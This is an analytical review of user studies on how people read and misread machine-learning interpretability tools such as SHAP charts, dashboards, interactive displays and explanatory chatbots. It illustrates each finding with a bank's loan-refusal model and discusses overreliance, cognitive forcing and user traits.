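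The harder task may have led less motivated participants to quit. Kaur and colleagues provided hints to prevent this, but do not report how many people in each group gave up. They also warn that a different task or different questions might change the results. One experiment with five questions is a good reason to test a tool before relying on it, but weak evidence that developers should go back to plotting everything by hand.

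### Experience, ease of use and confidence

Kaur and colleagues also looked for personal traits and features of the setup that were associated with satisficing. They present these results only as ideas for future experiments.

Neither time spent in machine learning nor familiarity with interpretability tools predicted whether people satisficed. People who had used such tools for more hours chose the eye-catching wrong answer less often, but that experience accounted for only about 9 per cent of the variation. People who knew more about what their tool could do also avoided that answer slightly more often. The researchers had excluded anyone who rated their own machine-learning experience below 2 on a scale from 0 to 7, so these results do not establish whether practitioners do better than beginners.

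People who found their setup more usable reported less effort and opened fewer hints. Kaur and colleagues treat both as signs of satisficing and conclude that usability encourages it. But easier software should take less effort regardless of how well people understand the model, so this is weak evidence that ease of use does harm. People who rated their setup less usable were more likely to choose the right answer that could also be reached by a shortcut, but they were also more likely to choose the common-sense wrong answer. The dashboards had the lowest usability ratings, and their users were no more accurate than people with simple plots.

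The most surprising result is that people who were less confident in their answers tended to be more accurate (the correlation was −0.25, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none). A designer might conclude that making users less sure of themselves would help them understand.

Another explanation is that the correlation was calculated across all five groups together, and people without a tool were both more accurate and less confident than the rest. Suppose confidence and accuracy were unrelated within every group, but people without a tool were one standard deviation less confident than the others. Given the published accuracy scores, the correlation across all 119 people would still be about −0.14. The confidence gap would have to be nearly twice as large to produce the full −0.25, so differences between the groups could easily explain part of the correlation but probably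 not all of it.

Checking for the same relationship within each group would help, but the groups had only 22 to 25 members. If a group of 25 showed a correlation of −0.25, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.2.

The other explanation is that understanding lowered people's confidence. The data did contain errors, and participants who suspected this were also more accurate. Someone who noticed that too many high earners were 38 would have had good reason to doubt the data and any answer based on them. Making the bank's chart look less trustworthy would not help its users notice such errors.

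### Letting people change the inputs

Interactive displays can work much better than those dashboards did. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) asked 199 online workers to learn how an algorithm sorted university applicants into four categories, from "strong reject" to "strong accept". The algorithm was a linear model with 15 attributes, such as test scores.

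Two groups could change an applicant's details and see how the decision changed, while two others could only scroll through a fixed set of applicants. One group in each pair also saw a bar chart of how the attributes added up to the decision. A fifth group saw only a list of the attributes.

Everyone then answered 12 questions. Cheng and colleagues hid the names of some attributes so that people could not rely on common sense. For example, one question was what would happen if "Unnamed Attribute 1" rose from 40 to 70. The averages below come from the paper's regression estimates.

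| Display | Correct answers (of 12) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Fixed applicants | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Fixed applicants and bar chart | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Adjustable applicant | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| Adjustable applicant and bar chart | 7.5 | 11.9 |

Cheng and colleagues report that people using adjustable displays answered about two more questions correctly than people using fixed ones, and took 4.75 minutes longer. Their calculation seems to count the group that had only a list among the users of fixed displays. Comparing each adjustable display with its fixed counterpart gives a gain of 1.5 to 1.8 questions and a little over four extra minutes. The gain is still substantial, and neither education nor technical literacy measurably changed it.

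The two experiments differed in many ways, including the participants, the models and a bonus that Cheng and colleagues paid for correct answers. But people also had to use the interfaces in very different ways. The admissions display had one main action, changing a value to see the decision, and many of the test questions were about exactly that. People with the dashboards had to choose between tabs, filters and ways of grouping the data before they could learn anything, and most stopped within a few minutes.

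Small details can also make interaction easier. In a design workshop for the admissions display, a participant pointed out that users could not tell whether a change had taken effect. The researchers added a loading animation and refreshed the decision after every change, even if the decision stayed the same. Without these, someone who raised a test score and saw no response would not know whether the score made no difference or the software had not registered the change.

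*Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) tested interactive explanations for a bird-identification model on 24 participants. The interactivity let them find information faster and explore the model beyond the immediate task, but some of the controls overwhelmed them.

### Making people think before they see the answer

People can ignore interactive controls. A stronger approach is cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick, habitual judgement as people make a decision. Doctors use versions of it, such as checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis.

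In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing designs on 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave the reduction in carbohydrates and the similarity in flavour as explanations. On a quarter of the meals, it missed the ingredient that needed replacing and suggested changing another.

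In the simple designs, the AI's suggestion and explanation appeared immediately, sometimes along with how confident the AI was. In the first forcing design, people had to click a button to see the suggestion and explanation. In the second, people made their own choice before seeing them and could then revise it. In the third, people had to wait 30 seconds to see them. The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient to remove.

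| | No AI | Simple designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

With the simple designs, people almost never found the right ingredient when the AI had missed it. Forcing more than tripled their success, but they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Forcing also did not improve overall accuracy, which implies that people did slightly worse with it when the AI was right. No forcing design was measurably better than the others.

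People rated the forcing designs as more complex. The more people trusted and liked a design, the fewer of the AI's errors they tended to catch. The forcing designs gave a larger benefit to people high in need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking.

This experiment measured how much people relied on the AI, not how well they understood it. Someone who has 30 seconds to look at a plate may notice the rice without understanding the AI any better. The results show that people can accept an answer too quickly and that a small obstacle can slow them down, but not that the same obstacle would help someone read a SHAP chart.

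Later results on reliance are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric judgements about the risk of violence. It also cites research in which people shown only part of the AI's solution relied on wrong answers less than people given no explanation, but people shown the whole solution relied on them least. Withholding information can therefore remove what a person needs to spot a mistake. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that too much disruption can also add to cognitive load and make people perform worse.

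### Explaining a model through conversation

A chatbot could spare people the work of finding the right chart, which caused much of the trouble with the dashboards. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people who judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants first decided alone, then saw an AI's advice and could change their decisions. The advice was correct for 70 per cent of the applicants.

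The first group saw only the advice. The second had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP, counterfactuals and partial dependence plots. The third could get the same explanations by choosing preset questions in a simple chatbot. The fourth used a version of that chatbot that brought the conversation back to the three features that had mattered most in the person's own first decision. The fifth could type any question to a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.

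| Average result | Advice only | Dashboard | Simple chatbot | Chatbot using the person's own reasons | GPT-4 chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the study | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Kept a right first decision when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |

In their tests, He and colleagues found no significant difference in understanding between people who used the chatbots and people who used the dashboard, although the paper's abstract reports that the chatbots gave people a better understanding. On the study's objective measure of understanding, the GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the other groups that received explanations. That measure is flawed because it compared the features that people said had influenced their own decisions with the features that SHAP ranked highest for the model. A loan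 officer who understood the model perfectly but disagreed with it would score badly.

The results on reliance are clearer. All four kinds of explanation made people more likely to abandon a right decision when the AI disagreed, and the GPT-4 chatbot had the worst result. He et al. suggest that the explanations gave people an illusion of understanding, and that fluent conversation made the AI more persuasive. Newer language models might explain the charts more accurately, but they might also make wrong advice more persuasive.

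These results also complicate the case for forcing and for extra effort. Every participant had to decide before seeing the AI's advice, as in one of the designs Buçinca and colleagues tested, but many still abandoned correct answers after seeing it. The GPT-4 group spent almost three times as long on the study as the group with advice only, but its final decisions were only about as accurate. Time spent with an explanation is therefore a poor sign that people are thinking critically about it.

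### What separates help from burden

Whether a display helps depends more on what users work on than on how hard they work. In the experiment by Kaur and colleagues, people with dashboards worked harder than people with simple plots and did no better. Finding the right tab or waiting for a chart to load teaches users nothing about the model, but they do learn about it when they change an applicant's test score and see whether the decision changes, because each attempt is a small experiment.

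It also matters whether people can find out that they are wrong. On a dashboard, the refused applicant could find the debts bar, see −0.10 and still expect to gain 0.10 by clearing the debts. A chatbot might not correct them either, unless they asked the right question or its designers had planned for this mistake.

The bank could instead ask the applicant to predict their score if they owed nothing. The applicant would probably add 0.10 to their current 0.50 and enter 0.60. The software would then run the model and show 0.70. The applicant would have to make only one prediction, and the model's score would directly contradict their mistaken reading.

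This design combines an adjustable input with a prediction made in advance. None of these experiments tested that combination on a SHAP chart, so the bank would need to try it out. But it has an advantage over asking people to commit to a decision before they see an AI's advice, because the software can always run the model to check people's predictions of its output. In the meals and loan experiments, the AI's answer could be wrong, so people who disagreed with it couldn't tell who had made the mistake.

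The same approach could help a developer check the bank's model. Suppose the developer had to sketch the expected ICE curve for debt before the tool displayed the real one. If someone had recorded missing debts as zero, the real curve might dip at £0 while the sketch did not. The developer would still have to work out why, but would be less likely to glance at the curve and move on. The tool would do the calculation and plotting, which teach the developer little, and leave the developer to predict and interpret the curve.

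Such questions are also a burden, especially for someone who uses the tool all day. A loan officer who has to make a prediction for every applicant may soon enter anything to get past the question. The bank could ask for predictions only during training, or only when the model does something most people wouldn't expect, such as counting an older low earner's age against them.

Measuring accuracy, time and self-rated effort together would help the bank decide what to change. If people finish quickly, answer wrongly and report little effort, the display may need a question that makes them stop and think. If they do the same but report a lot of effort, the bank should first try removing some of the controls.

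## Finding out which users will misread a tool

In all of these experiments, some people read a display correctly and others misread it. If the bank knew in advance who would misread its charts, it could give those people a different display or some training. Researchers have looked for traits that would identify them. Experience with machine learning and general education have the best support so far, but neither predicts errors well enough for the bank to know who can safely use a SHAP chart without help.

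### Experience with machine learning

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) tested whether data scientists could use interpretability tools to find common faults in data and models. The researchers interviewed six data scientists about problems in their daily work, then built those problems into census data on incomes. They watched 11 data scientists explore the data and a trained model. Six had GAM plots, five had SHAP plots, and all 11 had a printed tutorial. Kaur used the same census data again in the later experiment with 119 practitioners.

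| Problem | What the researchers did | Found by (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled gaps | Changed the ages of one in ten high earners to 38 | 4 |
| Outdated data | Asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work well now | 10 |
| Duplicate categories | Listed federal employees under three different names | 1 |
| Repeated information | Included education as two separate features | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Grouped weekly working hours into four broad bands | 3 |
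| Too few cases to learn from | Asked how to improve the model using explanations of 20 wrong predictions | 8 |

The researchers counted any sign of confusion, suspicion or a wish for more tests as finding a problem. Even so, participants found only about two and a half of the six problems on average. Most noticed the two that a question pointed to directly, but participants caught the four hidden in the data only a quarter of the time. They still rated their confidence in their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

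Most of them trusted the tools too much. One noticed the false peak at age 38, could not explain it, and decided that it "makes sense". Another ran a statistical test on age, found it agreed with SHAP, and concluded "All's good!", although the test used the same faulty data as the model. Several trusted the tools because they were public and popular. One who did not fully understand SHAP values assumed the tool displayed them "for a reason". Two people made the opposite mistake and largely gave up on their tool because it did not explain enough.

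The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, who saw the same kinds of plots but could not explore the data. Every plot had a score, such as a SHAP value, on one axis. When the researchers asked what the axes meant, very few people could say what the score represented.

| Description of the score axis | Plots explaining one prediction | Plots of one feature | Plots of overall importance |
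|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| No understanding | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

People in the last row often thought that the scores were the model's predictions or the true outcomes in the data.

For about half of the participants, the researchers rearranged the feature names on the plots so that the least important features appeared the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but rated it about as ready for use as the others did. Roughly two thirds of all participants thought the model was ready.

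People who had used machine learning for longer, or used it more in their daily work, answered more of the four plot-reading questions correctly. These two measures and a few others, such as familiarity with interpretability tools, accounted for about 27 per cent of the variation in scores. More experienced people were also more sceptical about the model and less willing to deploy it. Kaur and colleagues had not planned these analyses, but the results are the best evidence that any trait helps.

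They also fit the later experiment, in which experience did not prevent satisficing. A person can know how to read a plot and still not look at it carefully. One survey participant with two months' experience worried about the peak in the late thirties, while another with four years' experience saw no "red flags" in plots with rearranged names.

The two studies' findings on confidence seem to conflict. In the survey, people who were more confident in their understanding of the plots read them more accurately (correlation 0.49), whereas confident people in the later experiment tended to do worse. One reason may be that the survey questions covered only information shown on the plots, and that confidence is a better guide to how well people read a plot than to how well they understand its limits. The choice of tool may also explain part of the correlation, because the GAM group was both more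 confident and more accurate than the SHAP group.

### How experts and novices go wrong

Experience also seems to change the kind of mistake people make. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 experts and 11 novices use SHAP with a model that predicted which Titanic passengers survived. Participants thought aloud while using it, then answered ten multiple-choice questions. The groups were fairly similar. Everyone was between 21 and 30, nearly all had graduate degrees, and the experts rated their machine learning knowledge at 5.4 out of 7, against 4.5 for the novices.

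The experts first asked what the data were for and formed hypotheses, then checked them with a few SHAP plots. They often distrusted what they saw. One expert was unsure whether a SHAP value of −0.86 "is actually a slope". It is not, but the refused applicant reads the value for the debts as a slope without thinking to ask.

The experts' distrust also misled them. Some plots suggested that a few unusual records had skewed the model. Several experts blamed SHAP for this and took it as another reason to ignore the tool. Only two realised that the problem was in the data or the model, and that they could use SHAP to find it.

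The novices studied every plot closely and spent a larger share of the session on the tutorial than the experts did (12 per cent against 9). They treated SHAP as the truth about the data and did not check it by other means. One novice remembered a plot as showing that men were more likely to survive, although another had correctly read that women were.

Novices answered 80.9 per cent of the questions correctly and experts 74.2 per cent. Naqvi and colleagues attribute this to the novices' closer study of the plots, but the difference may be due to chance. It is 6.7 points with a standard error of about 7.0, giving a t value of 0.95, below the usual threshold of about 2 for ruling out chance. With groups this small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 21 points in the novices' favour to 8 points in the experts'. The researchers' observations of how people worked are more useful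 than these scores, though they come from only 23 people and one tool.

Finding real experts was also difficult. Naqvi and colleagues first advertised on Reddit and LinkedIn and received 400 responses with high scores on an established test of AI literacy. In interviews, most of these respondents knew much less than expected from their scores, and they were using generative AI during the study. A self-rating scale didn't help, because almost everyone had rated themselves highly. The researchers discarded this group and recruited again through university newsletters, professional groups and trusted contacts. They also asked the new recruits how they normally worked, and occasionally overruled a test score based on the answers.

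A bank that wanted to sort its staff by expertise would face the same problem. An online test is a poor measure of expertise if people can take it with a chatbot open. Asking them to talk through a recent piece of work takes longer, but their answers are harder to fake.

### Knowledge of the subject

A loan officer may know a lot about lending but nothing about machine learning. There is little evidence on whether such subject knowledge helps people understand a tool, and the results are mixed. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) cites research by Wang and Yin on predicting whether offenders would reoffend. Explanations that gave each feature's contribution met more of the researchers' goals, including understanding, when people knew something about the subject. Naqvi and colleagues cite other work in which explanations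 often helped only people unfamiliar with the task.

Background knowledge can help people notice that a plot looks wrong, but it can also help them invent a reason why it is right. In the 2020 survey, one participant approved of the model rating widowed people as more likely to be high earners, because they might have inherited assets. A novice in the Titanic study supposed that passengers with expensive tickets survived because they had more lifeboats. Neither explanation came from the model. A loan officer who saw the bank's model count an older low earner's age against them could easily invent a similar reason, perhaps that the applicant was about to retire, and never report the pattern.

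### Education, numeracy and graph literacy

The most detailed evidence on education comes from an experiment by Xuan and colleagues with 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Participants answered four questions about what the explanations showed and four about what they left out. People with more education did better on both. Each step up in education, such as from a bachelor's degree to a graduate degree, went with about a third of an extra correct answer out of eight. Someone with a graduate degree would therefore get about one more question right than someone who stopped after high school. Despite this advantage, many highly educated people will still misread a chart.

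A technical background helped less. People who had studied or worked in science, technology, engineering or mathematics correctly answered 2.74 of the four questions about what the explanations showed, on average, against 2.46 for everyone else. This gap could be due to chance (t is about 1.8). They had no clear advantage in recognising what the explanations left out. The paper also reports a much larger advantage of 2.31 questions, but that estimate applies only at the very bottom of the education scale, because in the paper's statistical model the effect of a technical background shrinks as education rises.

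The same model gives only weak evidence that taking part in studies of explainable AI teaches people to read explanations. Past participation looks helpful in the model, but previous participants averaged 2.50 correct answers and first-time participants averaged 2.51.

The most surprising result was that people who scored higher on a standard test of graph literacy, the ability to read ordinary charts, did slightly worse on the questions about what the explanations showed (the correlation was −0.20). People who are used to graphs may look at them less carefully, but the experiment did not test this. The relationship accounts for only 4 per cent of the variation, and the graph test had four questions. The bank should not conclude that good chart readers need extra help, but it also can't assume that they will understand the explanations correctly.

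Numeracy, or skill with numbers, could matter for a different reason. Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski (2020), in *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning*, started from fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological theory that people store a number both as an exact figure and as looser impressions of what it means, called gists. A loan officer who sees −0.10 might remember both the figure and the gist that debts hurt this application. The gist is often enough for a decision, but working out what clearing the debts would do requires attention to the figure and what it measures.

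Gleaves and colleagues expected numeracy to make people able to work with exact figures, and need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking, to make them willing. They also expected expertise in data science to help. To test this, they had people try prototype software that built machine-learning models automatically. Of 86 recruits, 38 completed both a software test and all the questions about themselves.

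The results supported the idea about ability but not the one about willingness. People who did well on tests of numeracy and cognitive reflection felt better able to understand the software's results. Need for cognition was more closely related to traits such as extraversion and conscientiousness than to the test scores, and that group of traits did not predict how well people felt they understood the results. Expertise in the subject of the data made no measurable difference. Participants' ratings of their own data-science expertise correlated with their ratings of their own number skills, not with their scores on the numeracy tests.

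However, the sample was small, and the researchers measured how well people felt they understood the results, not whether they understood them correctly. The findings are too weak to justify sorting users by numeracy, but they are a reason to study it further.

Cognitive reflection may be the more promising of the two. The test for it uses problems with a tempting wrong answer. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) describes research by Philip Fernbach and colleagues in which scores on this test predicted how prone people were to biases about the depth of their own explanations. The applicant's mistake is similar to the one about the ball. Adding 0.10 to the score of 0.50 is quick and feels right, and to avoid doing so the applicant would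 have to stop and ask what the bar measures. Neither Fernbach's research nor the study by Gleaves and colleagues tested whether cognitive reflection predicts the applicant's mistake.

### Need for cognition and personality

Researchers have studied need for cognition more than most traits, with conflicting results. Cau and Spano asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications. Some people had no AI, some saw only an AI's recommendation, and the rest saw a recommendation with one of four kinds of explanation. People high in need for cognition decided no more accurately than people low in it, and reported similar mental effort. The study was large enough to make a big difference in accuracy unlikely. If people low in need for cognition got 70 per cent of decisions right, people high in it would probably get between 66 and 75 per cent right.

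Some earlier studies did find differences. People high in need for cognition benefited more from the forcing designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested. Cau and Spano also describe two studies by Millecamp and colleagues on music recommendations. In the first, explanations made people low in need for cognition more confident about the playlists they created and made people high in it less confident. In the second, the trait did not affect how people perceived the explanations.

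One possible reason is that people had to open the explanations themselves in the first music study but always saw them in the second. If so, need for cognition may mainly affect whether people engage with an explanation when the design leaves that choice to them. This would also fit the results on forcing, where people had to do some thinking of their own. But it does not explain every result that Cau and Spano cite. In a nutrition study, people high in need for cognition learned more from explanations even without a forcing design, and a study with mazes found no evidence that the trait affected overreliance.

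These studies mostly measured decisions, confidence, learning or reliance, so they are weak evidence about who will misread a chart. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of the field, also cites research in which people low in need for cognition helped train a model and were less satisfied when explanations were added to the task. That could be a reason to keep explanations short, but satisfaction is a poor measure of understanding.

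*User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) tested a wider range of traits and measured understanding directly. Its 149 participants, most with little experience of AI, had 20 minutes to check a model that labelled online comments as toxic or non-toxic. LIME highlighted the words that had mattered most to each label, and participants could correct the labels and the importance assigned to words. They then answered 12 questions, worth 15 points in total, about how the system worked.

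Only two traits predicted the scores. Older people did worse, by just under two points for every 30 years of age. People who scored higher on openness, meaning curiosity and interest in new ideas, also did slightly worse. Gender, experience with AI and the other four personality traits had no measurable effect. All the traits together accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation in scores. People's ratings of their own understanding were unrelated to how much they understood (correlation 0.01).

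There is reason to be cautious about both positive results. Several of the questions concerned how to use the interface, so older participants may have had more trouble with the software than with the explanations. The researchers measured all five personality traits with only ten questions, and note that this questionnaire is less reliable for openness. The result for experience doesn't contradict the 2020 survey of data scientists, because nearly everyone in this study was close to a beginner.

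### Eyesight and the stages of reading a display

Poor eyesight or colour blindness can cause trouble before any of these traits come into play. Labarta and colleagues include eyesight in their model of how people take in explanations, which they call CUE (Cognitive Understanding of Explanations). It has three stages:

| Stage | What the reader does | How it could go wrong with the bank's SHAP chart |
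|---|---|---|
| Perception | Sees the parts of the display | A colour-blind applicant cannot tell the bars that raise the score from those that lower it |
| Comprehension | Works out what the parts say | The applicant sees the debts bar but does not know that it shows a fall in the score |
| Interpretation | Connects this to how the model behaves | The applicant expects clearing the debts to add 0.10 |

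The stages are useful to a designer because each type of failure needs a different remedy. For example, better colours will not help someone who misunderstands what the −0.10 is compared with. Labarta and colleagues acknowledge that people may move back and forth between the stages or guess.

The heatmap study by Labarta and colleagues also tested this model. Of the 455 participants, 78 reported a visual impairment, most often colour blindness. Everyone saw heatmaps in three colour schemes and judged whether an AI had classified each image correctly. People with impaired vision were less confident and said the task took more effort, but they were just as accurate as everyone else.

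That equal accuracy means little, because both groups were close to guessing. When hardly anyone can do a task, the results can't show whether poor eyesight makes it harder. The researchers treated effort as a sign of problems with perception and confidence as a sign of problems with comprehension, but either rating could reflect something else. They conclude that the results support their model, but the results suggest that the display was more tiring for some people, not that it made them understand less.

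One of the colour schemes, Cividis, was designed for people with colour blindness, but the gap in confidence between people with and without impaired vision was larger with Cividis than with an ordinary blue, white and red scheme (0.46 against 0.30, where 0 means no difference). This is a good reason to test an accessible design on the people it is meant for. The bank could also avoid relying on colour by writing "lowered the score" next to the debts bar.

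### Tailoring, training or one design for everyone

Nimmo and colleagues argue that their results count against personalising explanations to fine details of each user's character. They suggest that people without technical training may be more alike than different. But they tested only one display, so they could not find out whether some people needed a different one.

Tailoring is only worthwhile if the best display differs between groups. If educated people read both SHAP charts and ICE curves better than everyone else, but both groups do best with ICE curves, the bank should show everyone an ICE curve. Education would predict who makes mistakes but wouldn't help the bank choose a display.

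Even if the best display differs between groups, the bank still has to identify the groups correctly. Suppose half of its applicants are good at reading charts and half are not. The table shows how many questions about their applications they might answer correctly.

| What the bank does | Good chart readers | Poor chart readers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows everyone an ICE curve | 80% | 50% | 65% |
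| Shows everyone a written explanation | 70% | 60% | 65% |
| Gives each group its better display | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Does the same, but misjudges a quarter of each group | 77.5% | 57.5% | 67.5% |

Perfect tailoring gains five points here, and misjudging one person in four halves that gain. A short questionnaire could easily have that error rate. The bank could instead show everyone the curve with a written explanation beneath it. This might achieve most of the gain without a questionnaire, provided that people use the version that suits them and the extra material doesn't overwhelm them.

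The evidence for improving the display itself is stronger. In the admissions experiment by Cheng and colleagues, neither education nor technical literacy measurably changed the benefit of an adjustable display. In the survey of 197 data scientists, people with GAM plots read them more accurately and with less effort than people with SHAP plots. The researchers in both studies assigned the displays at random, so they have better grounds for saying that the display made the difference than anyone has for saying that a trait did. (The GAM and SHAP plots did describe different models, although the two were about equally accurate.)

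Naqvi and colleagues suggest a compromise between tailoring and a single design. Everyone would start with a simple summary and could open details of how the tool calculated its values. The tool would also prompt novices to check explanations against the raw data. The sceptical expert could then find an answer to the question about slopes without everyone else having to read the details. The researchers have not tested this design. One weakness is that someone who is confident in a wrong reading has no reason to open the details, so anything that prevents a common mistake should be visible from the start.

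Training could help with mistakes that the display cannot prevent, but handing out a tutorial is not enough. Everyone in the 2020 studies had access to one, and hardly anyone could describe the score axis accurately. Practice may work better. Novices in the Titanic study often misread the denser plots at first but improved during a session of a little over an hour, though explaining their thinking aloud may have helped. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, many people were still guessing after practice with feedback. Neither study compared trained people with untrained ones.

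The bank would also need to train each group differently. Loan officers could practise on prediction questions with feedback. Developers could practise tracing odd-looking plots back to planted faults, since several of the experts in the Titanic study blamed the tool instead. Training applicants is much less practical because they may see only one chart in their lives, so the bank has to rely on a good display for them.

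A more direct way to find out who will misread a chart is to ask people about it. The bank could ask the refused applicant to point to the debts bar, say whether the debts raised or lowered the score, and explain what they conclude from the chart about clearing the debts. Someone who cannot find the bar may need larger print or clearer labels, someone who thinks the debts raised the score needs a better key, and someone who expects clearing the debts to add 0.10 needs to see the ICE curve. The bank could then help each person with the mistake they had made, without guessing at their personality or education.

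## Taking account of the task and the workplace

How well people understand an interpretability tool can change with the situation. A loan officer who reads a SHAP chart correctly in a training session, with plenty of time and one question to answer, may misread the same chart at work, where there is a queue, a lending target and a customer asking for advice.

### What the user wants to find out

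People use interpretability tools to debug or audit a model, decide a case, or contest a decision. They would ask different questions about the refused loan for each purpose, and could answer few of them from a single SHAP chart.

| Purpose | A question about the bank's model | What the applicant's SHAP chart shows |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Has someone recorded missing debts as zero? | Almost nothing, since this applicant's debts are on record |
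| Auditing | Does the model mark down older people on low incomes? | Nothing about other applicants |
| Deciding the case | Should the officer overrule the score? | Which details counted most, and so which to check against the file |
| Contesting the decision | Would correcting a wrong debt figure have changed the result? | That the debts counted against the applicant, but not the effect of correcting them |

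An officer could therefore understand the chart well enough to explain the refusal, then use it to give bad advice. The job may even encourage this misuse. One practitioner told Hong and colleagues that bank staff want to grant more loans, so they look for explanations that suggest how to turn a refusal into an acceptance. An officer could easily mistake the debts bar for such an explanation.

In other settings, people's working knowledge may protect them from the same mistake. Another interviewee, a doctor who worked on hospital models, had been reluctant to show explanations in case people took the listed features for causes, but became keen on them after concluding that medical staff already know the difference. For example, a fast heart rate can be a sign of disease, but slowing the heart does not cure the patient. This is one person's impression, and nobody tested the staff.

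### When checking is worth the effort

Once people know what they want to find out, they still have to decide how carefully to look. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose that people weigh effort against benefits, often without noticing. A person can do the task alone, check the AI's answer or accept it. Accepting takes almost no effort but fails whenever the AI is wrong. People check when checking takes little effort compared with what they expect to gain.

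The researchers use this account to explain why explanations often fail to stop people from accepting wrong answers. If an AI lists the ingredients it has recognised in a meal, going through the list takes about as much effort as judging the meal, so people have no new reason to check the AI's answer.

To test the account, they ran five online studies with 731 people. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was usually right about 80 per cent of the time. The mazes were small (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) or large (50 by 50). Some people saw only the AI's answer. Others also saw its route, either highlighted on the maze or written as a list of directions such as "left, up, right". Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the route could catch the error. The researchers measured overreliance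 as the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accepted.

| What changed | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|
| Medium mazes instead of small ones, with no explanation | Rose |
| Highlighted route added to small or medium mazes | No clear change |
| Highlighted route added to large mazes | Fell |
| Written route added to mazes of any size | No clear change |
| Highlighted route instead of a written one, in medium or large mazes | Fell |
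| Pay of 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct large maze | Fell |

The highlighted route helped only in the large mazes, which were hard to solve without help. The written route contained the same information but saved little effort, because people still had to trace it through the maze.

Another version marked the rest of the route in blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version were each shown three wrong answers, and nobody accepted any of them. With so few answers, the true acceptance rate could still be around 6 per cent, but the result suggests that people readily reject an answer when the display makes the error obvious.

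The effect of pay also fits the account. In that study, the AI was wrong on four of the 16 mazes. At the higher rate of pay, someone who checked perfectly would have earned an average of 12.5 cents more per maze than someone who accepted every AI answer. At the lower rate, the difference would have been a quarter of a cent. However, the highlighted route seems to have reduced overreliance more than the fifty-fold rise in pay did (by 2.47 compared with 0.93 on the scale of the paper's statistical models). An employer may therefore reduce overreliance more with a display that is easier to check than with a bonus for accuracy.

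In the last study, people chose between a larger reward with only the AI's answer and a smaller reward with its route as well. They gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 to see a highlighted route than a written one, and they gave up more for a highlighted route in medium mazes than in small ones. People therefore valued explanations more where the account predicts that explanations save more effort.

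This account has much in common with satisficing, and Vasconcelos and colleagues describe people as satisficers. But if people stopped at the first acceptable answer whatever the setting, neither the pay nor the form of the explanation would have mattered. A more flexible version of satisficing could explain the results, since better pay might raise people's standard for an acceptable answer. The maze results are evidence against a fixed level of laziness, but they do not show that people calculate how much effort to make.

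The two views differ more on ease of use. After an experiment with 119 practitioners, Kaur and colleagues suspected that usable tools encourage people to stop early, while the maze studies suggest that easier explanations encourage checking. Both could be right, because a display can be easy to read without being easy to check. A highlighted route that crosses a wall is visibly wrong, but nothing on a SHAP chart looks wrong when the applicant mistakenly expects to gain 0.10 by clearing the debts, so the applicant has no reason to spend effort looking for a mistake.

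For this reason the account is better at predicting who will catch an AI's error than who will understand the AI. A person who spots the crossed wall knows the answer is wrong but learns little about when the AI tends to fail. Vasconcelos and colleagues also point out that SHAP and similar methods give only a rough idea of what drove an output and may not help people judge whether that output is correct.

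They did not test high stakes either. The person with the most at stake is often not the one checking, so people may not check more carefully when a mistake could ruin someone, though it seems natural that they would. The refused applicant may care a great deal about the loan, while the officer has 40 other files to finish. High stakes also don't make a confusing chart easier to read.

### Working against the clock

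A deadline makes each minute of checking a bigger sacrifice, so the same account predicts that people in a hurry will accept more of what they see. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) supports this with an experiment in which participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, both alone and with an AI's estimate to help. The researchers compared the two sets of estimates to measure anchoring, meaning how far the AI's figure pulled people towards it. Anchoring was stronger under time pressure.

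The AI gave these participants a number without an explanation, so the experiment does not show that hurried people misread charts. But it does give the bank reason to worry that an officer with one minute per file may settle on a figure close to the model's score of 0.50 and use the SHAP chart only to justify it. The words "compared with the average application" will not help if the officer does not read them.

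The experiment with the GPT-4 chatbot showed that extra time does not guarantee better understanding. The bank should find out how officers spend the time they have for each file before giving them more.

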